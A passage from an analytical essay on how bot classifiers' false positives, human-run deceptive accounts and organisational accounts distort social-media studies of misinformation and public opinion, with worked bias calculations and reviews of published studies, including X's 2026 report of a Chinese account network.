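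Shao and colleagues took a random sample of 1,000 accounts that had shared at least one article from a low-credibility site. Botometer could score 915 of them, and 54 (6%) scored above 0.5. Those 54 accounts posted 31% of the sample's tweets linking to such sites. Among the 961 most active sharers that Botometer could score, 33% scored above 0.5.

Some of the paper's results don't rely on bot labels, so classifier errors cannot affect them. For example, the more tweets an article received, the more those tweets came from a small number of accounts, some of which posted the same link hundreds or thousands of times. Posting one link a thousand times is also good evidence of automation by itself.

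The 31%, by contrast, depends heavily on which of 54 accounts are really bots, because those accounts averaged 66 tweets each, compared with about nine for the others. If Botometer wrongly flagged 2.5% of people, about 22 of the 54 would be human, and a higher error rate at the looser 0.5 threshold would raise that number. The 31% could still be about right if the most active of the 54 were all bots, but it could fall sharply if a few of those were human enthusiasts.

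The finding that the most active sharers are more likely to be bots holds up better. Shao and colleagues reached the same conclusion with other thresholds, though the estimated numbers changed a lot. In one analysis, of accounts that listed a US state in their profiles, raising the threshold from 0.4 to 0.6 cut the number of tweets by likely bots from 1.14 million to 0.59 million. Researchers can therefore rely more on the ranking of the groups than on any percentage.

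Trying several thresholds doesn't test for every kind of error, though. If Botometer gives a retired partisan who retweets all day a score of 0.9, she counts as a bot at 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6. Shao and colleagues did check whether bot scores were related to activity, and found no correlation (−0.007) across 11,190 accounts that Botometer had evaluated.

That check is reassuring but not conclusive, because it pools bots and people. Shao and colleagues point out that many bots post very little and still get high scores. If quiet bots and very active people both score high, the average score could be about the same at every level of activity, even if the false positive rate rises with activity among people. Testing for this would require a set of very active accounts known to be human.

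Shao and colleagues also found that likely humans retweeted articles posted by likely bots as much as those posted by other humans. They infer that people can't tell the two apart. But labelling errors also tend to produce findings of no difference. If many of the accounts in the bot group were people, we would expect others to retweet them about as much as they retweet other people.

Likely bots were most common among the accounts that shared an article in the first seconds after it appeared on Twitter, and the accounts with the highest scores tended to mention users with more followers. One account mentioned Donald Trump in 19 tweets that linked to the same false story about illegal votes. The timing result seems fairly reliable, since few people share an article within seconds of its publication. However, a website's own feed also posts at that moment, so some of the early accounts may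 not be fake readers.

### Studies that found a smaller role for bots

*The spread of true and false news online*, a 2018 study by Vosoughi, Roy and Aral, seems to reach the opposite conclusion. It found that false stories spread further than true ones, that bots sped up both, and that people, rather than bots, were more likely to spread the false ones. Shao and colleagues see no contradiction, because Vosoughi's team studied a small set of fact-checked stories, whereas theirs tracked everything that the 120 sites published. They add that the other study did not look at bots that reshared links first posted by people.

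Labelling errors might account for some of the remaining disagreement. Vosoughi's team found that false stories spread further than true ones by comparing stories, which doesn't require bot labels, but their explanation that people rather than bots caused the difference depends on those labels. They also used Botometer, and if many of the accounts it flagged were people, the flagged group would have shared true and false stories much as everyone else did. The finding that bots boosted both equally is therefore less well supported than the finding that false stories spread further.

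False positives don't weaken some conclusions, such as a finding that bots had little influence. Adam Dunn's team concluded in 2020 that bots played a limited role in exposing American Twitter users to criticism of vaccines. Nearly all of the flagged accounts that Gallwitz and Kreil later checked belonged to people, so removing the false positives would make the role of the flagged bots even smaller. Only bots that Botometer missed could overturn the conclusion. The same flags could not have supported a claim that bots played a large role.

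*Characterizing YouTube and BitChute Content and Mobilizers During U.S. Election Fraud Discussions* (2022) reaches a similar conclusion about discussions of fraud in the 2020 US election. The study labelled 2.8% of the accounts that shared links to videos as bots, and the paper calls their role relatively small. False positives wouldn't undermine this conclusion either, but the number of accounts is a weak measure of influence, since 6% of the accounts in Shao and colleagues' sample posted 31% of the tweets.

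*Bots, disinformation, and the first impeachment of U.S. President Donald Trump* likewise found that a small number of bots wrote a disproportionate amount of the content. These bots shared lower-quality news than people did, but their language was less toxic. Misclassification could have contributed to the difference in toxicity, because classifiers often wrongly flag organisations' accounts as bots, and a charity's posts are usually politer than an argument between strangers. Misclassified organisations are less likely to explain the difference in news quality, since most would presumably raise the bots' average.

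Of these studies, *Bots are less central than verified accounts during contentious political events* (González-Bailón and De Domenico, 2021) depends least on bot labels for its main conclusion. It compares bots with verified accounts during the Catalan independence referendum of October 2017 and the Yellow Vest protests in France in late 2018. González-Bailón and De Domenico collected nearly all the tweets with relevant hashtags, from about 630,000 and 880,000 accounts respectively, and labelled the accounts with their own classifier, trained on public collections of bots and people.

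The classifier labelled about four accounts in ten as unverified bots, which would be some 350,000 in the French case alone. That share is well above every estimate in the previous section and is probably too high. González-Bailón and De Domenico themselves warn that it is an open question how well such classifiers work on unfamiliar data.

Their third category, "media", contained verified accounts that behaved like bots, such as those of news organisations, journalists and public figures. These made up less than 1% of accounts but received far more retweets than expected by chance. The difference remained after the researchers controlled for the numbers of followers, accounts followed and retweets made.

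That conclusion would hold even if the classifier had mislabelled many accounts. Both groups of unverified accounts were well behind the verified ones, so moving accounts between "bot" and "human" would leave the verified ones ahead. The classifier also determined which verified accounts counted as media, since those it didn't flag went into the human group. If those accounts were popular too, this would have narrowed the gap. The bigger limitation is that nobody could repeat the study on X, because the method depends on Twitter's old checkmark.

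González-Bailón and De Domenico also found that unverified bots were slightly more prominent than people. This finding does depend on how individual accounts were labelled. An unverified trade union branch or local newspaper is likely to get more retweets than a private citizen. If the classifier mislabelled enough of these accounts as bots, that alone could explain the difference.

The researchers also asked whether bots explain why some news outlets were more prominent on Twitter than their web audience would suggest. Outlets with more bots among their retweeters did better on Twitter, but the pattern disappeared when the researchers looked at bots as a share of each outlet's retweeters. They conclude that bots were not responsible. But random labels would give the same result, because about 40% of every outlet's retweeters would then be labelled as bots.

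### Deceptive accounts that people run

Even a perfect bot classifier would miss much of the deception on social media, because people run many of the deceptive accounts. Darren Linvill and Patrick Warren of Clemson University's Media Forensics Hub uncovered more than 3 million tweets by paid Russian trolls.

A study that compares bots with humans counts accounts run by paid trolls as human. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 human accounts belong to paid trolls who post 50 false stories each, while the other 980 users post one each. The trolls would then account for about half of the false stories in the human group. A researcher could correctly report that people spread more false stories than bots did, and a reader could wrongly conclude that gullible ordinary users were the main problem.

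Foreign accounts that pose as locals are another example. X exposed a number of them in November 2025, when it began to display the country where an account is based. Such accounts also operate on Facebook. Axios' *China fueling U.S. data center resistance, AI groups claim* (2026) describes one called "Indiana Life", which has 44,000 followers, is run from Bangladesh and repeatedly warns that data centres will harm the state. A similar page called "Kansas Life" is also run from Bangladesh.

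The people behind such pages may write every post by hand, and the posts may be accurate. Axios mentions a user in Poland who based a post about data centres and pension funds on a real prediction by the head of BlackRock, the investment company. The deception in "Indiana Life" is about who is speaking, which a bot score doesn't measure.

A country label only partly measures foreign influence. It would also mark an American student in Warsaw as foreign, and a foreign operator who routes traffic through a virtual private network (VPN) may appear American.

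Some operations combine people and software. OpenAI's case study *"Data Center Bandwagon" Campaign* (June 2026) describes ChatGPT accounts that the company had banned. The users were probably a social media team at a private Chinese technology company that worked for provincial governments. They wrote prompts in Simplified Chinese, used VPNs to reach ChatGPT, and asked for short comments and cartoons that blamed data centres for higher electricity bills. They posed as Americans from various backgrounds.

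They also asked for code to automate logins and manage interactions across several platforms, so at least some of their accounts may have been cyborgs. They had ChatGPT edit a work report that recommended keeping backup accounts and building believable personas on Facebook with posts about daily life. Such posts would probably lower an account's bot score by making it look more like an ordinary person's.

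OpenAI could describe all this because it had the users' prompts and documents. An outside researcher would have seen only the posts.

Finding a deceptive account still doesn't show that it persuaded anyone. González-Bailón and De Domenico cite a study that found no identifiable change in the attitudes or behaviour of American Twitter users exposed to the Internet Research Agency, the Russian troll operation. They caution that such studies are rare because they require survey answers and Twitter data from the same people over time.

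### The network that X announced in August 2026

On 27 August 2026, X announced that it had found about 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts, the bot farm mentioned in the first section. About 200 of them, or one in a thousand, had posted in a way that X said "could manipulate a legitimate debate" about American AI and energy policy. TechRadar notes that X gave no details of what the other accounts had been doing, who operated them or how many people the posts had reached.

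*X's Chinese data centre bots had almost no audience* (Stan, 2026) describes Darren Linvill's search for the posts, which Business Insider first reported. Linvill searched for "capacityauction", an obscure hashtag visible in X's screenshots, on a Clemson platform that keeps data from suspended X accounts. He found 90 posts, all from January, and at least 59 accounts with no engagement.

Many of the posts linked to local news about an auction held by PJM, an American grid operator, where the price of generating capacity had hit its cap. Others carried AI-generated cartoons of data centre owners getting rich while families opened their electricity bills. Each account had posted two or three times before X suspended it.

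"No real humans saw these posts about data centers," Linvill told Business Insider, and he called the episode a "non-story". He thinks X probably suspended the accounts before they gained any followers.

His evidence covers at least 59 of the 200 accounts, or about 30%, so it doesn't establish the claim in some coverage that most of them went unnoticed. The search would have missed any account that never used that hashtag. People can also read a post without liking or sharing it, so a post with no engagement may still have had readers. X could settle the matter by publishing the number of views. Its own announcement had 3.2 million, according to Stan.

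The accounts may well belong to the operation OpenAI described in June. OpenAI's case study mentions the same hashtag, cartoons on the same theme and links to news about the same kind of auction. A shared hashtag doesn't prove that the same people ran both, but if it was the same campaign, X was announcing something OpenAI had made public almost three months earlier.

Before X's announcement, Linvill had been looking for Chinese involvement in the debate. "We haven't found much," he says in Michigan Public's June story *The theory taking the rich by storm* (2026). He thought Chinese accounts cared more about what Americans think of China than about local disputes in the United States.

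Ben Nimmo, who leads OpenAI's investigations of such campaigns, similarly told reporters that the operation his team found had tried to interfere in an existing debate rather than create one, according to Axios' *China-linked operatives used ChatGPT to influence data centers debate* (2026).

Small audiences are common for operations like this. In *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research is Good Again*, DiResta (2026) recalls six networks, three linked to China and three to Iran, that Twitter removed before the 2022 US midterm elections. Of their 705,864 tweets, 592,333 (84%) received no likes. The most successful tweet had 31,303 engagements, so a total or an average would reveal little about the typical post. DiResta helped lead this research at Stanford and has a stake in defending it, but these are simple counts from data that Twitter gave to outside researchers.

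In 2026 X published screenshots without naming the accounts. Linvill could check part of the announcement only because Clemson had its own archive.

Some people had started to treat opposition to data centres as a Chinese invention. Axios' *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* (2026) quotes Jim Prosser, a former head of corporate communications at Twitter, who was worried by the talk of a "Chinese psyop". He pointed out that the Republican governor of Texas and the Democratic governor of New York agreed on the issue. X's owner, Elon Musk, has a financial interest in data centres through his AI businesses.

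There is plenty of evidence of real opposition. In an August 2026 University of Pennsylvania survey, 61% of Americans opposed new data centres in their area, up 12 points from February and March. Other polls have found less opposition. One from Harvard and MIT found 32% opposed and 40% in favour, but even 32% is tens of millions of people. Residents have also turned up at council meetings in large numbers. The posts that Linvill found date from January, before the rise in the Pennsylvania survey, so they probably didn't cause it.

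A bot classifier could make the confusion worse. Suppose 100,000 accounts had posted against data centres, including all 200 from the network. At the 2.5% false positive rate from Rauchfleisch and Kaiser's test, a classifier would wrongly flag 2,495 people. Even if it also caught all 200 bots, 93% of the accounts it flagged would belong to real opponents.

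## What misclassification does to measures of public opinion

A study of public opinion that removed bots before counting would also exclude those wrongly flagged opponents of data centres, while one that removed nothing would count press offices and bots as citizens. How much either choice distorts the result depends on how the researcher turns posts into a percentage.

### From posts to a percentage

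He, He and colleagues (2021), in *Why do people oppose mask wearing?*, collected 771,268 location-tagged American tweets from January to October 2020 that contained terms such as "mask". One classifier removed the 60% that were unrelated to wearing masks against Covid-19. A second removed tweets without a personal opinion, such as those that only shared a link, which left 267,152. A third, trained on 500 hand-labelled tweets, sorted these into support and opposition.

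The team first tried four ready-made sentiment tools, which measure whether a text is positive or negative, but their F1 scores were only 52% to 59%. One reason is that someone who swears while telling others to wear a mask sounds negative but supports masks.

Opposition made up about 20% of the tweets in late February 2020, when the US health authorities were advising against masks. It fell to about 10% by early April and then mostly stayed between 10% and 15%. These are shares of tweets, so someone who tweeted 50 times is counted 50 times.

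Poddar, Mondal and colleagues (2021), in *Winds of Change*, counted users rather than tweets. A classifier labelled 15.7 million English tweets about vaccines as for, against or neutral. A user counted as a supporter in a given period if they had posted at least three of these tweets and more than 70% of them were for vaccines, or as an opponent if more than 70% were against. Two annotators checked 300 of the resulting labels and found 291 correct.

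The rule leaves most users unclassified. In 2020 it classified 46,872 users as opponents and 54,771 as supporters, but another 362,765 had posted enough tweets and showed no clear majority either way. Opponents were therefore 46% of the users with a clear stance and 10% of all users with enough tweets. Both figures describe the data accurately, but they give very different impressions of public opinion.

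### How organisations bias the estimate

None of these steps separates people from organisations. An organisation has no vote, age or sex, so it does not belong to any public a pollster would survey. Yet it may post every working day for years, and McCorriston and colleagues estimate that its posts reach an audience nearly three times as large as a person's.

Write c for the organisations' share of whatever the researcher counts, s_O for support among organisations and s_P for support among people. The measured support is (1 − c)s_P + c × s_O. Subtracting the true figure, s_P, gives the bias:

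bias = c(s_O − s_P)

Suppose that 80% of organisations and 50% of people support a policy. The table uses McCorriston and colleagues' data to show how much support a researcher would measure.

| What the researcher counts | Organisations' share | Measured support | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts | 9.4% | 52.8% | 2.8 points |
| All posts the accounts ever wrote | 5.4% | 51.6% | 1.6 points |
| New posts, at recent posting rates | About 12% | 53.7% | 3.7 points |
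| Views of all posts, if organisations reach three times as many readers | About 15% | 54.4% | 4.4 points |

Collecting more posts does not reduce this bias. With 267,152 independent tweets, the margin of sampling error would be about 0.2 points, so a researcher could confidently report 52.8% and still be wrong by 2.8 points.

The bias also depends on how much organisations' views differ from people's. If both held the same mix of views, organisations would cause no bias, whatever their share. There is little direct evidence on how large the difference usually is, but organisations do post differently. As noted earlier, their tweets about scientific papers are more faithful to the findings. *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* also found that verified accounts strayed further from the findings than others did. Removing verified accounts as a shortcut for removing organisations would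 therefore remove accounts that tend to behave in the opposite way on this measure.

*Topic and Sentiment Trends in Semaglutide Discussions on X* (2025), a study of posts about the drug sold as Ozempic and Wegovy, separates individuals from organisations. It averages the sentiment of each user's posts, so that a prolific account counts only once, and then compares the two groups in 21 areas of interest.

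A constant bias cancels out when a researcher compares two months, but the bias changes if the organisations' share of the conversation changes. Suppose that share rose after a disaster from 8.9% to 16.6%, the lowest and highest shares in Pandey and colleagues' collections. The bias in the invented example would grow from 2.7 to 5.0 points, so support would seem to rise by 2.3 points even if nobody had changed their mind.

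Comparisons between places have the same weakness. *Comparison of Mask-Wearing Behavior on Social Media*, published in April 2026, mapped the share of tweets against masks in American states and Japanese prefectures. Washington, DC, had the lowest share of any American area, which the study interprets as less resistance to masks. That may be right, but Washington also has many federal agencies, associations and charities. If their accounts were in the data, they probably posted official advice. Suppose that in every place 10% of people's tweets opposed masks and none of the organisations' tweets did. A state where organisations wrote 5% of the tweets would show 9.5% opposition, and a city where they wrote 30% would show 7%.

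Organisations probably had less effect on He and colleagues' national figure. Only 12% of the organisations in the McGill sample had ever tagged a location, compared with 21% of people, so organisations would make up about 5.6% of accounts that had tagged one. Even if all of them supported masks, they would lower measured opposition only from a true 10% to about 9.4%. The classifier that removed tweets without a personal opinion probably reduced their effect further.

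### What an organisation filter changes

The next table shows the invented example after filtering, using the error rates given earlier for Humanizr and M3. The calculation assumes that the people each classifier wrongly removes hold typical opinions, and that the classifier's errors are unrelated to how much an account posts.

| Filter | Organisations left, by accounts | Bias | Organisations left, by posts | Bias |
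|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.4% | 2.8 points | 5.4% | 1.6 points |
| Humanizr, balanced | 1.2% | 0.4 | 0.7% | 0.2 |
| Humanizr, natural, all the data | 3.5% | 1.0 | 1.9% | 0.6 |
| M3 | 2.0% | 0.6 | 1.1% | 0.3 |

On these figures the balanced version of Humanizr is clearly the best choice, but it also removes 11.8% of the people, and those it removes are probably not typical. Someone whose profile and posts look like an organisation's is more likely to be a consultant or a campaigner than a teenager.

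The cost of removing them has a formula too. Write f for the share of people the filter wrongly removes and s_R for support among them. The people who remain will differ from people as a whole by:

bias = f / (1 − f) × (s_P − s_R)

If 65% of the people wrongly removed by the balanced version support the policy, compared with 50% of people overall, removing them lowers measured support by 2.0 points. The organisations it misses raise measured support by 0.4 points, so the final estimate is about 1.6 points too low, compared with 2.8 points too high without the filter. If 80% of the wrongly removed people supported the policy, the same share as among organisations, the estimate would be about 3.6 points too low, a larger error than without the filter.

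The natural version removes only 1.4% of people. Its estimate would be 0.8 points too high if support among those people were 65%, and 0.6 points too high if it were 80%. This version leaves more organisations in the sample, but its results depend much less on who the removed people are, so it is the safer of the two when a researcher knows nothing about them. Reading 50 of the removed accounts would give a rough idea of who those people are.

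### Real people removed as bots

Bot filters also remove people, often without removing many bots. In He et al.'s mask study, mentioned earlier, Botometer flagged 29 of 500 random users, none of whom was a bot. Two of the researchers had checked users' profiles, posting histories and conversations with others, and they agreed on all of the first 100 users before going on to the other 400.

The team kept all 29 because removing them could bias the results. That was sensible, since many of them were very active and the study counted tweets. If each of the 29 had tweeted five times as often as the others, removing 5.8% of the users would have removed about 24% of the tweets. If opposition to masks had also been 20 points higher in those tweets than in all tweets together, removing them would have lowered measured opposition by about 6 points.

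Very active users are still a problem for a study that counts tweets, because each of them influences the result far more than one citizen should. Counting each person once, as Poddar and colleagues did, is better than excluding these users, because it keeps their opinions and gives them the same weight as everyone else's.

Poddar and colleagues did the other hand check from the pandemic, which found one bot among 68 flagged accounts. They had run Botometer version 4, with a threshold of 0.5, on the 675 users who had changed their stance on vaccines, the group they most wanted to understand. Relying on the scores would have removed 67 real people, a tenth of the group. Some subgroups were tiny. For example, only 21 users had moved from opposing vaccines before the pandemic to supporting them in 2020, so losing two or three could have changed the findings about them. The team did not check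 the 607 unflagged users, so a few bots may have remained.

Some researchers still use the same cutoff without checking it. *The Niche Connectivity Paradox* (2025), a study of vaccine hesitancy, labels every user above 0.5 on Botometer version 4 as a bot. It justifies the cutoff on the grounds that the scores in its data form two clusters with a natural break at 0.5. But as explained earlier, version 4 tends to produce two clusters because of the way it combines its forests, so the break is not evidence that the accounts themselves fall into two kinds.

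Bot filters remove some kinds of people more often than others. Among the 121 flagged accounts in the vaccine collection that Gallwitz and Kreil examined, at least 17 belonged to people with academic or professional credentials, mostly in medicine or public health. A study of attitudes to vaccines that removed these accounts would lose some of the best-informed participants, who probably support vaccination more than most.

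The effect on an overall percentage would still be modest. Botometer wrongly flagged only about 3.7% of the people in that collection, so even if their support for vaccines was 30 points above average, removing them would lower overall support by about 1.2 points. Removing them would matter much more in a study of what health workers say.

A bot filter is also a poor substitute for an organisation filter. At least eight of the 121 accounts that Botometer flagged, or about 7%, belonged to organisations, including a Tanzanian insurance company and a university's kidney department. Unless Gallwitz and Kreil left many other organisations unnamed, that is about the share one would expect if Botometer had flagged accounts at random.

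Removing bots can distort measured opinion more than leaving them in. Suppose 100,000 accounts posted about data centres, including the 200 from the Chinese network, all of them opposed. If 61% of the people were opposed, as in the Pennsylvania survey, the bots would raise measured opposition by less than 0.1 points. A filter that wrongly flagged 2.5% of people would remove about 2,500 of them. If most of those were committed campaigners and 90% were opposed, measured opposition would fall by about 0.7 points.

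Researchers could settle such questions for their own data by publishing results with and without the filtered accounts, but this seems to be rare. *Social bots weaken activist cohesion* (2026), a study of Black Lives Matter networks, does something similar by rerunning its models with bot thresholds of 0.65 and 0.75. As with Shao and colleagues' thresholds, this check can't reveal errors among accounts with very high scores.

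### Reweighting users to match a population

Even a sample with no organisations or bots would not represent the public, because some groups use Twitter more than others. Pollsters have a similar problem when young people don't answer the phone, and they correct for it by giving more weight to the young people who do. Twitter does not publish its users' ages or sexes, so Wang and colleagues used M3 to estimate them.

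They took 3.2 million users whose inferred locations were in 30 European countries, removed the accounts that M3 classified as organisations, and sorted the rest by age group and gender. They then compared the number of users in each region with the 2011 census. In the simpler version of their method, each group has an inclusion probability π, the share of its members who are on Twitter. If M is the number of users from a group in a region, the region's population N is the sum over all groups:

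N = Σ M / π

A regression finds the values of 1/π that best fit the known populations. If one in every 50 women over 40 is on Twitter, 1/π for that group is 50, so each of its accounts represents 50 residents.

Wang and colleagues tested the method by leaving out one region at a time, predicting its population from its Twitter users and measuring the error.

| Information used | Average error |
|---|---|
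| Number of users only | 88% |
| Users by gender | 61% |
| Users by age | 59% |
| Users by age and gender | 54% |
| Users by age and gender, with census counts for each group | 33% |

The last model also let the inclusion probability vary with the number of users in a region. When the researchers left out a whole country instead of a region, its error rose to 81%, so weights learned in one country don't work well in another.

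They also repeated the region test with organisations left in, treating each as a person of the age and gender M3 assigned. Removing organisations reduced the error slightly in four of the five models, but the differences were not statistically significant. Organisations were concentrated in large cities, where they could cause considerable error, while most regions had very few. This seems to be the only published test of reweighting with and without organisations.

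The test measured headcounts, however, and organisations could matter more for opinions. Reweighting can magnify their effect. Suppose people over 40 are half of the population but only a fifth of the people on Twitter, and a program assigns every organisation to that age group. Among 1,000 accounts there would be 181 people over 40 and 94 organisations, so organisations would make up 34% of the group. Weighting the group to half of the total would make organisations 17% of the weighted sample and raise the bias in the invented example from 2.8 to 5.1 points. Real misassignments would be less extreme, but organisations should be removed before weighting.

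The weights also depend on M3's estimates, which are good for gender but poor for age. M3's average F1 on accounts in 32 languages was 0.915 for gender and 0.425 for its four age groups.

Weighting also assumes that Twitter users think like non-users of the same age, sex and region. Newer methods make the same assumption. *PoSSUM* (2025) uses language models to survey social media users, then estimates opinion in each demographic group with a statistical model and weights the groups to match the population. The model can estimate opinion in groups with few or no users, but only if the people missing from the sample don't differ systematically from sampled people in the same group.

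Another approach is to correct against a known result. *Large Language Models Meet Stance Detection* (2025), a survey, describes an election study that compared a simple count of users with three adjusted counts. Adjustments based on similar cities and on past election results did better than both the simple count and traditional polls. Correcting against a past election can remove the bias that organisations introduce without identifying which accounts are organisations, as long as their share and leanings have not changed since.

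The most direct way to exclude organisations and bots is to keep only accounts that match a registered voter. *The relationship between offline partisan geographical segregation and online partisan segregation* (2025) linked nearly one million Twitter accounts to American voter records. A charity can't register to vote, so it could enter the sample only through a mistaken match. But the matched users were younger, more male and more Democratic than the general population, so the sample would still need weighting.

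### Official accounts and the people behind them

An organisation filter leaves employees in the sample, and their posts may reflect their employer's views as well as their own. Palosaari and colleagues studied 241 organisations involved in Finnish climate policy, including ministries, companies, parties and campaign groups, from 2017 to 2022. They sorted 8,384 accounts into four levels: an organisation's main account, its subdivisions' accounts, its executives' personal accounts and its other members' personal accounts. The last two levels made up 87% of the accounts, so even a perfect organisation filter would leave more than 7,000 of them in a study of Finnish opinion on climate change.

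The official accounts posted mostly in office hours and peaked on weekday mornings, which may be due to scheduled posts. Members' accounts followed the working week less closely. The gaps between posts looked like those of human users at all four levels, so a filter based on irregular timing would not separate official accounts from personal ones.

Palosaari and colleagues treat retweets about climate change as a sign of agreement, and the groups also differed in whom they retweeted. Official main accounts were the most likely to retweet within their own sector, such as business or government, and ordinary members were the least likely. Executives retweeted one another more than any other group did. An algorithm that divided the organisations into camps placed few of them in the same camp at every level.

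Retweets are only a rough guide to opinion, and Finnish climate policy is a small field in which many of these people probably know one another.

The bias formula also applies to employees. Suppose that people whose profiles name their employer made up 8% of a sample, about their share in Pandey and colleagues' collections. If 65% of them supported a policy that 50% of everyone else supported, they would raise measured support by 1.2 points. Unlike organisations, they are members of the public and shouldn't be removed. They bias the estimate only to the extent that their share of the sample exceeds their share of the population, and a researcher who knew users' occupations could correct this by weighting for them.
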